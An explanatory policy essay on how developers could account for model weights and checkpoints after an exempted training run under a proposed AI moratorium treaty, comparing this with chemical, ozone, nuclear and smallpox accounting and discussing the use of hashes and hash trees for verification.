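# Final reports and custody declarations for model weights trained under a moratorium exemption

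## What a training exemption is and what is owed when the run ends

A moratorium on AI training is a legal ban on training AI models above a stated size or capability. A training exemption is permission for a particular training run, or a class of runs, that the moratorium would otherwise forbid, for instance to build a medical model. No such moratorium is in force, so nobody holds an exemption yet. The most detailed draft of a moratorium comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out fifteen articles of a treaty that the United States and China would lead, including rules for exempted runs.

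Those rules mostly cover the time before a run starts. When the run ends, the developer has a finished model, saved earlier versions and usually several copies of each. The exemption holder, meaning the developer or state that received the permission, would owe two documents accounting for them to the body that granted it ("the agency" for short, and the Coalition Technical Body in the MIRI draft). In the final report, the developer states how much computing the run used, how the model did in tests and which files the run produced. In the custody declaration, it states who holds those files, where, in how many copies and under what protection.

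### What a training run leaves behind

A present-day AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, the developer's software feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. The software compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

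Hardware fails during runs that last for weeks, so developers save the state of the model at intervals, as checkpoints. A checkpoint from the last days of a run can be nearly as capable as the final model, so an account of the weights that left out the checkpoints would be of little use. The first long phase of training is called pre-training. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples or reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards good answers. Post-training changes the weights, so each round produces a new model to account for.

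The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of floating-point operations it performs, or FLOP. Suppose the agency grants an exemption, capped at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, for a language model with 240 billion parameters, only 30 billion of them active for any one token. Many developers build models this way because they are cheaper to train and run. The developer trains the model on 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so the run takes about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is somewhat less than the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024.

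The draft measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips. Under its assumptions, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish this run in about three weeks. The run produces a file that does not wear out. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 480 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary solid-state drive.

Running the model also takes far less hardware than training it. Under the MIRI draft, only clusters larger than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, must be in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold largely because 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so nobody could do much forbidden training on a cluster that small. But 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each have 1,280 gigabytes in total, more than twice what the example model's weights occupy. A stray copy could therefore run on unmonitored machines.

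As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The draft's commentary says it is infeasible to stop people from using those weights, and the draft tries only to prevent large modifications to them. An exempted run would add one more model of that size, but on the day the run ends there are few copies and the developer can still say where they all are. That is the practical argument for requiring the developer to account for the weights that day.

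### Article IV of the MIRI draft

Article IV lets anyone train a model below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without telling the agency. Runs between that and 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, need approval, and the treaty forbids training above the Strict Threshold. Post-training has a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. The authors intend this ceiling for models older than the agreement, but the article's wording covers any post-training run. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they used compute as a proxy. They describe their figures as best guesses that need further study.

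The limits are low by industry standards. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the draft from May 2026, reports about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. The limits are deliberately low to leave a buffer, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computing each year.

Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the state where it takes place must send the agency a report containing all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Agency staff examine the data under supervision, on site or through a secure channel, and their access is logged. If the developer gives them too little, the agency can refuse the run for that reason alone. American and Chinese inspectors check on site that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Training can start only after both sides approve in writing, and either can withhold approval or demand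 changes. During the run, the agency may monitor progress, order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities, and request checkpoints, "including the final trained model". The developer may make small changes to the procedure if the agency has cleared them in advance, and must report each one when it happens.

The agency may authorise exemptions, called "carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, supervises the agency, and either member can veto a carveout. A carveout may give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP a presumption of approval, or it may allow a run larger than 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight. The example model needs the second kind.

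The draft sets no upper limit for a carveout, so the cap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is specific to the example. The wording of such a cap would need to make clear whether the developer may spend leftover compute on post-training. The example run leaves 2 × 10^23 FLOP unspent, which is twice the draft's ceiling for post-training.

Under Article II, AI development that breaks the training limits without the agency's explicit authorisation counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article XII permits other states to respond, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. An exemption holder that overshot its limit would therefore want an agreed figure for the computing it used, and so would everyone else.

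The companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries an earlier version of the treaty. *Article IV* of that version sets the same thresholds, but it allows a run to go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice. In the 2025 paper, a run cannot start without written approval from both sets of inspectors.

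The rule for exemptions changed too. The web version requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, which has fifteen members in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, so an exemption needs ten governments in favour if all of them vote. In the paper, the agency grants the exemption, and it stands unless the United States or China objects. Whether that is looser depends on relations between the two countries. If they are rivals, each could block every exemption the other's companies want, but if they are on good terms, they could allow runs that the council would have refused.

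Two smaller edits affect end-of-run reports. The web version's duty to report covers runs "between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP". Read literally, that excludes the runs above 10^24 that a carveout allows. The paper extends the duty to every run above 10^22. In the web version, the agency also keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, while in the paper it passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. An exemption holder drafting a final report would have to assume that both governments will read it, which is a good reason to settle early how much technical detail the report must contain.

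### What the draft leaves out at the end

Neither the fifteen articles nor the appendix on staged adoption requires a report when a run ends, a register of copies of the weights, or notice when weights change hands. The agency can request the final model and, under Article XIII, require tests of it, but in both cases it has to ask. By contrast, states must keep a register of large chip clusters, update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The appendix describes a preliminary stage in which the United States and China would exchange confidential annual disclosures on their most consequential AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centres, but the appendix expressly excludes weights.

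Omitting a closing report is easier to defend for runs in the middle band than for exempted runs. The authors chose 10^24 FLOP because they do not expect models below it to be dangerous with current algorithms, and there is little point in counting the copies of a harmless model. They also leave the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex, which could include a closing report. But an exempted run may produce a model above the size they consider safe. Such a run is allowed because of its purpose, yet a later fine-tune can adapt the model to other purposes, and the draft requires no report of a fine-tune below 10^22 FLOP.

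Under Article XV, a state that withdraws from the treaty must give twelve months' notice and use that time to help the agency certify that the state will be unable to deploy dangerous AI systems afterwards, including systems above the treaty's thresholds. It must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets", such as chipmaking equipment. A lawyer could argue that these assets include weights. But without a register of copies, the agency could not tell whether the state had given them all up, and the state could run any it kept on its remaining clusters of sixteen H100s or fewer.

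### The law in December 2026

The closest proposal to a moratorium in the US Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for it. The summary lists no exemptions from the pause. The agency's tasks would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence, which would require knowing where every copy is. Individuals who break the rules would face up to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the bill's unveiling in September, described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though Democrats take over in January.

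Three other proposals, none of them law, would let frontier development continue under regulation. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards limiting training itself, since officials could require a company to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities or on the inputs to their development. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

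The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, describes an earlier version of the bill. That version still shows how far such bills are from requiring developers to account for weights. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold more than fifty times the size of the example run. Developers would have to report any theft of weights and publish a report on each model before or when they deploy it. No duty would arise when training ends, so a developer that stored a finished model without deploying it would not owe that report.

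The closest duties in existing law come from the European Union's AI Act and three American states. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models shortly before Roll Call published *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) in June. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act, which requires approval before a model's release, would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. All of these measures apply to models that developers remain free to train.

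### A final report for the example model

The developer of the example model might begin its final report with the terms of the exemption and the cap of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and compare the cap with the computing it used, which was 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run plus whatever went into restarts, abandoned attempts and post-training. The report would then list each change the developer made to the approved training procedure. It would give the results of the final tests and describe the methods closely enough for the agency to repeat them. It would identify the final weights and every checkpoint by a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does, and note which checkpoints the developer has kept and which it has destroyed. The custody declaration would name the holder, location and protection of each copy, supported by a register of copies that the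 developer keeps up to date. Finally, the developer would undertake to report later fine-tunes and other derivative models, any transfer of the weights (including public release) and any theft. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to report only the changes to the training procedure without being asked, and it would report each one as it happened.

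## How existing treaties account for exempted materials

Governments already ban or restrict several dangerous materials but let some people make or keep them if someone accounts for them afterwards. Four of these systems, covering chemical weapons agents, ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear material and the smallpox virus, offer precedents for the end of an exempted training run. Governments designed them for physical materials, so some of their methods fail for a file that anyone with access can copy.

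### Chemical weapons agents

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The convention's strictest rules apply to the chemicals in Schedule 1. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, these chemicals have been used as weapons or easily could be, and have very few peaceful uses. They include sarin, a nerve agent, and saxitoxin, a shellfish poison with some use in medical diagnosis.

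The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a member country make, acquire, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts those purposes justify. The country may never hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and it may not make or otherwise acquire more than one tonne in a year. A country that made 600 kilograms in March, used it all and made another 600 kilograms that September would stay within the limit on holdings but exceed the limit on acquisitions.

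Most production must take place at a single small facility in each country, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. The government must describe the facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before it opens, and give the same notice of planned changes. Ninety days before each year begins, the government forecasts what the facility will make and why. Within 90 days of the year's end, it declares how much of each chemical the facility made, consumed, received and sent out, and which precursor chemicals were used. It also declares the amount stored at the end of the year and the largest amount stored at any time during the year. Without the second figure, the declaration would not show a large stock that was built up and run down within the year.

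Inspectors then check the declaration on site and install monitoring instruments. At the main facility, they verify the quantities and compliance with the one-tonne ceiling. At other approved facilities, which may make up to ten kilograms a year, they also look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and for signs that someone has diverted the declared ones. India's National Authority (2024), which receives these notices, says the OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting a Schedule 1 facility. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes is exempt from these declarations and inspections.

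A member country may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member country, which may not pass them on to a third. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead, except that for five milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, they may give notice as late as the time of the transfer. Both governments also list the transfer in their annual declarations, with the quantity, recipient and purpose, so the OPCW can compare two accounts of every shipment. The two accounts do not always match, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) devotes an annex to resolving the discrepancies.

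### Ozone-depleting substances

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the closest equivalent to a training exemption. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but its member countries can then vote to allow a fixed quantity for a particular use. For years the main example was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used as propellants in asthma inhalers.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) sets out the procedure for essential-use exemptions under the Montreal Protocol. A company applies to its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use. A technical committee and the panel review the nomination, then the member countries decide at their annual meeting and may attach conditions. A use counts as essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible substitute exists. Even then, the countries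 should permit new production only if existing stocks are insufficient and users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the amount they need.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/9*, a government that has had an exemption reports on it by 31 January each year, using a form called the Secretariat's *Reporting accounting framework for essential uses other than laboratory and analytical applications*. The table uses the form's line items, with invented figures for one country and one chemical.

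| Line of the form | Where the figure comes from | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount exempted for the year | The countries' decision | 100 |
| Acquired by production | Government's report | 60 |
| Acquired by import | Government's report, naming the countries of manufacture | 30 |
| Total acquired | 60 + 30 | 90 |
| Authorised but not acquired | 100 − 90 | 10 |
| On hand at start of year | Last year's closing figure | 20 |
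| Available for use | 20 + 90 | 110 |
| Used | Government's report | 85 |
| Contained in exported products | Government's report | 40 |
| Destroyed | Government's report | 5 |
| On hand at end of year | 110 − 85 − 5 | 20 |

The form does not subtract the 40 tonnes in exported products, presumably because the 85 tonnes used already include them. It makes it easy to see whether the country acquired more than its allowance. It is much less useful for detecting losses, because the closing stock is calculated by subtraction and nobody has to weigh it. If three tonnes had leaked or a worker had sold them, the form would still show 20 tonnes on hand, and the government would carry that figure into the next year. The opening figure can also be doubtful because, according to a note to the form, governments may be unable to estimate what they held on 1 January 1996, when the CFC phase-out took effect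 in industrialised countries.

The inhaler exemptions have now ended, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Reporting provisions and clarifications associated with reporting of information*. Recent accounts come from a parallel exemption for "critical" uses of methyl bromide, a fumigant. Porter and Pizano (2024), in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues*, report that countries requested 18,700 tonnes for 2005 and less than three tonnes for 2025. By 2024 Canada was the only country left with an exemption. It was allowed 4.650 tonnes for growing strawberry plants in 2023, and it reported importing and using exactly that amount, with nothing left at the end of the year.

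The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed Canada another 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and asked for a report by 1 February. The Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) shows that Canada had submitted its accounts by late August 2026.

Canada's figures cover very little of the world's methyl bromide. Porter and Pizano point out that only countries applying for an exemption have to report their stocks, and they do not know what happened to the stocks that earlier applicants reported. They estimate that stocks left over from before 2015, which nobody has to report, may come to about 1,000 tonnes, more than 200 times Canada's allowance for 2023. A training moratorium could repeat this mistake if the duty to account for weights ended with the exemption, since the weights would still exist.

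Neither the form nor the decision behind it provides for inspectors. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that handles the protocol's reporting, can still make some comparisons between countries' figures. Every country must send it annual data on production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of the year. For 2024, exporting countries named the destination of 99% of their exports by weight, and the Secretariat passed the totals on to those destination countries. Importing countries identified the source of only 72% of their imports. For the same year, 197 of 198 countries eventually reported, but only 170 met the deadline.

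Atmospheric measurements provide a check on compliance that does not depend on national reports. Scientists measuring CFC-11, a banned chemical once common in insulating foam, found that emissions were higher than they would have been if countries were complying with the ban. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, argued that the episode called for a comprehensive review of the Montreal Protocol's monitoring, reporting and verification (EIA 2021). By then the concentration was falling again as expected, but the exact scale of the unexplained emissions was still unknown. The case is evidence against relying on national reports, but it also shows that people outside the reporting system can detect a violation if the banned activity leaves a trace.

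### Nuclear material

To detect a loss, the ozone form would need a second, measured figure for the closing stock. Nuclear safeguards include such a measurement. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons of their own accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model for these arrangements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. The safeguards are meant to detect promptly any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use.

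The country divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas". These are places where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves, and everything present. For each area the operator keeps a running ledger. Imports, deliveries and plutonium newly made in a reactor increase the balance, while exports, shipments and measured waste reduce it. The country reports every change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Periodically, staff also take a physical inventory, measuring what is actually there, and the country sends in the results within 30 days, with a list of every batch. The gap between the ledger and the physical inventory is the "material unaccounted for":

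material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a store held 120.0 kilograms of plutonium at its last physical inventory. Since then it has received 35.0 kilograms and shipped 48.0, and the IAEA has exempted 0.3 kilograms from safeguards at the country's request. The ledger balance is therefore 106.7 kilograms. Staff measure the stock and find 106.3, so 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for.

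That may mean nothing, because every measurement has some error. Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is 0.2 kilograms for each of the two inventories and 0.1 kilograms each for deliveries and shipments. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the balance is the square root of 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1², or about 0.32 kilograms. Even if nobody had taken anything, a discrepancy of 0.4 kilograms or more in either direction would occur about one time in five. A discrepancy of two kilograms would be more than six times the typical error, and the operator would have to explain it. The IAEA therefore reports its conclusion for each area as an amount unaccounted for, with limits of accuracy.

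IAEA inspectors compare the reports with the operator's records, take their own measurements and put seals on containers. They may make some routine visits without warning. The country must also send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material. It must do the same if the barriers around the material have changed unexpectedly in a way that could have let someone remove some, even if nothing appears to be missing.

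A safeguards exemption releases nuclear material from the accounts. This is almost the opposite of an exemption from a training moratorium, which permits a forbidden act and creates a duty to report on it. A country can request a safeguards exemption for gram quantities inside instruments, for example, and for up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, under a formula that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts at its weight times its enrichment, and uranium below that at its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. One kilogram of allowance covers about 1.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, or 80 kilograms enriched to 5%.

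When material is exempted, the operator records a removal, as in the example above, and records an addition if safeguards resume. If the country wants to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material, it must arrange for safeguards to apply to the exempted material again.

A country exporting more than a kilogram of plutonium, or the equivalent in uranium, normally notifies the IAEA at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. The notice gives the destination, the dates and the point at which the receiving country takes responsibility. Inspectors can measure and seal the shipment but may not delay it. If the material will not be under IAEA safeguards in the receiving country, the exporting country must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer within three months.

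The IAEA's confidentiality rules are much stricter than those in the MIRI draft, whose agency would pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. The IAEA may not share what it learns through safeguards with any country, except that it may give limited information to its governing board. It can also examine especially sensitive design information on the country's premises, without taking copies. An exemption holder worried about trade secrets would much prefer the IAEA's terms.

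A balance covers only the material recorded in the ledger, so a country with a secret enrichment plant could submit perfect accounts for all its declared sites. A later IAEA booklet on strengthened safeguards therefore sets the wider goal of credible assurance about both the declared material and the absence of undeclared material and activities.

### Smallpox virus

Smallpox virus is more like model weights than plutonium is, because it multiplies. The World Health Organization (WHO), which declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, allows only two laboratories to keep the live virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at the Vector institute in Koltsovo, Russia. The WHO also limits how much of the viral DNA any other laboratory may hold and restricts passing it on. The DNA needs separate rules because a laboratory can copy it cheaply, and skilled scientists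 could rebuild the virus from enough of the genome.

In 2014, staff at a US government laboratory near Washington found decades-old vials of smallpox virus that had been forgotten in a storage room. Until then, the United States had believed in good faith that its whole stock was in Atlanta.

A material balance would not have exposed the mistake, because the vials were missing from the opening stock and every later count was consistent without them. Only a search of the rooms could find them. A developer could make the same honest mistake with a checkpoint that an automatic backup had saved, or one that an engineer had copied to another cluster to investigate a fault and then forgotten. Before its first custody declaration, the developer would need to search its storage systems for unlisted files, as well as confirm that the listed files were where they should be.

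### Why copying defeats a material balance

A material balance works because matter is conserved. If someone takes two kilograms of plutonium from a store, the store holds two kilograms less, and they have to falsify a measurement or a record to hide the difference.

The same equation would not detect an unrecorded copy of the example model's weights. Suppose the developer begins a quarter with three copies of the final weights, makes two more and deletes one. The register lists four copies, and inspectors find four, each with a hash that matches the one in the final report. The number unaccounted for is 3 + 2 − 1 − 4 = 0. If an employee also copied the 480-gigabyte file to a private drive during the quarter, the developer would still have four copies and the result would still be zero, no matter how many copies the employee made.

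A line of algebra shows where the method breaks down. Assume that the opening count was complete and that every recorded deletion really happened. Then:

hidden copies = copies unaccounted for + copies made without a record

The same relation holds for plutonium, with kilograms in place of copies, but plutonium is harder to make without a record. Making it takes uranium, a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. The reactor also generates power, and the IAEA's model agreement lists the relationship between power generated and plutonium produced among the data that accounts may be based on. An inspector can therefore estimate how much plutonium a declared reactor should have made. Unrecorded production is possible, but it is slow and expensive and tends to leave evidence, so a balance close to zero is reassuring. Copying weights takes a drive and permission to read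 the file, so a zero balance for weights shows only that no declared copy has gone missing.

Comparing a count of copies with the declared number would reveal the disappearance of a drive holding a declared copy from a data centre, but not the likelier kind of theft, in which the thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place.

One reply is that nuclear accountancy has never been used alone either. The IAEA's model agreement pairs it with seals and surveillance, and a developer could likewise log every access to the weights and restrict the connections through which files can leave. Good logs would limit how many copies could go unrecorded, much as a reactor's power records limit how much plutonium could, though I would not consider the two equivalent.

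Physics determines a reactor's power output, but a log is another file. An insider with enough access could alter the log or copy the weights by a route it does not cover.

Model weights also have no counterpart to the air samples that exposed the CFC-11 emissions, because a copy stored on a drive emits nothing. Running the model consumes electricity, but the example model can run on sixteen H100s, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored.

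The older systems are also lenient towards small quantities, because a small amount of a physical material does less harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention spares laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year, and the IAEA can release a kilogram of plutonium from the accounts. The same leniency would not work for copies of model weights, because a single copy can do whatever the original can and its holder can make more. A training regime can instead be lenient about weak models, as the MIRI draft is with runs below 10^22 FLOP.

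Most materials exempted under existing treaties get used up. Canada's account for 2023 closed at zero because growers had released the whole allowance into the soil. IAEA safeguards end when nuclear material has been consumed, diluted until it is unusable, or made practically irrecoverable. Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so the account stays open until the holder erases every copy. Proving that no other copy survives is a separate difficulty.

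### What carries over to weights

Computing, unlike weights, is used up. A chip-hour used for one run is not available for another, so the exemption holder can reconcile its computing with the permit much as a government fills in the ozone form. For the example model, the permit exempts 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the main run used 1.8 × 10^24. If restarts, abandoned attempts and post-training used another 1.2 × 10^23, 8 × 10^22 FLOP would remain. As with nuclear material, the agency should not accept this remainder without a second figure from an independent source, such as records of how many chips ran and for how long.

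Existing regimes also limit where exempted material may be held. The WHO authorises two smallpox laboratories, and the Chemical Weapons Convention concentrates most production in one facility per country. A vial or drum found anywhere else is a violation in itself, so nobody needs to work out which shipment it came from. An exemption could similarly name the data centres that may hold the weights. A copy found elsewhere would then be evidence of a breach, even if the developer's register balanced.

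Requiring notice before a transfer and banning onward transfer also make sense for weights, but both measures are less effective than they are for physical materials. A shipment of plutonium takes days to prepare, which gives inspectors time to measure and seal it, while a developer can send 480 gigabytes of weights over a fast connection in minutes. Advance notice would still let the agency examine the recipient's security before the file arrives, and reports from both sides would let it compare their accounts, as the OPCW does. The ban on onward transfer is harder to enforce for weights than for sarin, because a recipient can pass on a copy and still produce the original for every inspection.

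Deadlines for model weights would have to be much shorter than those in existing treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 90 days after the end of the year and the ozone form about a month, while changes in a nuclear inventory can go unreported for almost two months if they happen early in a month. Those intervals suit physical materials that move by truck. For weights, it might be sensible to require a custody declaration on the day the run ends, when there are few copies, and a register entry whenever anyone makes, moves or deletes a copy. The periodic report could then follow the chemical declarations and give the largest number of copies that existed at any one time, as well as the number on the closing date.

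The most useful nuclear rule for model weights may be the one that requires a country to file a special report when someone could have removed material. An exemption holder might never find evidence that someone had taken a copy. If it had to report whenever an unauthorised person could have read the files, for instance after an intruder obtained an administrator's password, the agency would learn of possible thefts that counting copies cannot detect.

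## Identifying the weights without handing them over

A final report is of little use unless an inspector can tell, perhaps ten years later, exactly which weights it covers. A hash identifies the exact file, and the developer can give it to the agency without revealing any of the weights. A product name is not enough, because developers often keep the same name when they change the weights.

### Computing, lodging and comparing a hash

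The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code called a hash, which people usually write as 64 digits and letters. It cuts the file into blocks of 64 bytes, starts with a fixed 256-bit value, and mixes in each block in order. The value after the last block is the hash. The example model's file has 7.5 billion blocks, or 480 gigabytes, so a processor core that handles one to two gigabytes a second needs four to eight minutes.

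A small change anywhere in the file alters the whole code. The SHA-256 code for the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

On the day the run ends, the developer would compute the hash of the final weights and enter it in the final report. The agency would record the hash with the date and return a signed receipt, so that neither side could later substitute a different one. The agency could also publish the hash so that anyone who found a suspicious file could check whether it was the declared model. An inspector who found a file in a data centre years later would compute its hash and compare it with the recorded one. The inspector would need to use a machine that the developer does not control, since a doctored program could print the expected hash for any file.

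A match is strong evidence because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. The developer has the best opportunity to try, since it could prepare both the real file and a harmless one for inspectors before lodging anything. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, roughly 190 trillion times the number of arithmetic operations in the example run. But older methods have failed. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same code under SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256. Weights can outlast a hashing method, so it would be prudent to lodge codes from two unrelated methods and to hash the file again, under supervision, if either starts to look weak.

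### One code for thousands of pieces

An inspector has to read all 480 gigabytes to check a single hash, and a mismatch doesn't show where the files differ. A hash tree solves both problems. Suppose a file has four pieces, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each piece, then hashes the codes for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results together. The last code, called the root, covers the whole file. To check C alone, an inspector needs only that piece, the code for D, the joint code for A and B, and the root.

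If the developer cuts the example file into four-megabyte pieces, the tree has 120,000 pieces and 17 levels above them. An inspector can check any piece with 17 codes, or 544 bytes. Suppose the developer also saved 200 checkpoints of the same size. Eight more levels join the roots of the 200 checkpoint trees, and one 32-byte code then covers 24 million pieces and 96 terabytes of data. The developer could submit that code and later use eight other codes to show that a particular checkpoint was in the set.

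Inspectors can also use the tree for spot checks, reading a random sample of 500 pieces, which is two gigabytes instead of 480. If 1% of the pieces differ from the declared ones, the sample will include at least one that differs more than 99% of the time. But if only one piece differs, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

### What a match proves

A match proves that this exact file existed by the date on the receipt, but showing that it came from the declared run requires evidence about the training itself. The developer could have submitted the hash of an older, weaker model and withheld the new one. It could even have hashed a file of random numbers, because the result would look just as plausible. Hashes also cannot show that the developer made no other models.

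The hash lets the agency link its documents, since the test results, the custody declaration and any later notice of transfer can all cite it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose checking that the weights in secure hardware during an evaluation match those in training or deployment. Without such a check, a developer could submit a less dangerous model for testing.

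A mismatch is much weaker evidence, because two files can hold practically the same model and have different hashes. If someone changes one of the 240 billion weights by the smallest possible step, the model will behave as before, but the hash will be completely different. The hash also changes if an engineer saves the same numbers in another order or in a file format with a different header.

Developers often convert weights from 16 bits to 8 to make a model cheaper to run, and this changes nearly every number. For example, a weight might be 0.73046875 in a common 16-bit format. The nearest value in a common 8-bit format, without rescaling, is 0.75. About sixteen neighbouring 16-bit values also round to 0.75, so an inspector cannot recover the original weights from the 8-bit file.

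An honest developer could therefore have many files that match nothing in its final report. To avoid this, the report could specify the order and format of the numbers, and the developer could submit its conversion program along with the hash. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, an inspector can run it on the declared file and check whether the result matches the 8-bit copies. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a program of this kind to turn a 16-bit model into one that calculates entirely in whole numbers. These measures would not identify weights that a thief has altered to disguise them, which requires other methods.

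### How much access the agency should have

The agency could settle for the hash, or it could ask for more.

| Level of access | What the agency learns | Added risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Hash only | The file's identity, but nothing about what the model can do | None |
| Supervised inspection on site | Whether the developer's files match, and the results of agreed tests | Small: visitors come near the weights, but nobody takes a copy away |
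| Access on request | Anything it can find in the files it asks for | Another copy, exposed in transit and for as long as the agency keeps it |
| Deposit of a full copy | Anything it can find, at any time, even if the developer has closed down | A permanent extra copy, stored with those of other developers |

The MIRI draft provides for access on request. Its agency shares whatever it receives with the American and Chinese governments, so on a literal reading, one request for the weights would create three new copies, one each at the agency, in Washington and in Beijing.

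Each extra copy of the weights raises the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer keeps three copies at separate sites, and each has a 1% chance of being stolen in any year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 26%. A fourth copy at the agency raises it to 33%, and two more with the governments raise it to 45%. The agency might guard its copy better than a small company would, but it would hold many developers' models, and a single break-in could expose them all.

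The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also relies on developers giving access on request. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have to supply any materials the testing programme needed, possibly including weights, training data and code. A developer that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill provides for classified testing, but it has no rules on how the department must protect the weights or when it must delete them. Nor does it specify whether a developer could comply by letting officials test the model on the developer's premises. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a tracking page for the bill, lists no action since its referral to committee on 29 September 2025. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before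 the current term ends in January.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers routinely declare their weights, training and usage data, and training code. This is more than the Senate bill could demand, but the technology used would keep the contents confidential, even from officials. One option is a "trusted cluster", a group of computers whose security both sides have checked and which takes in large amounts of data but lets very little out. If each test released only a pass or a fail, an inspector would need 3.84 trillion tests to extract the example model's weights one bit at a time.

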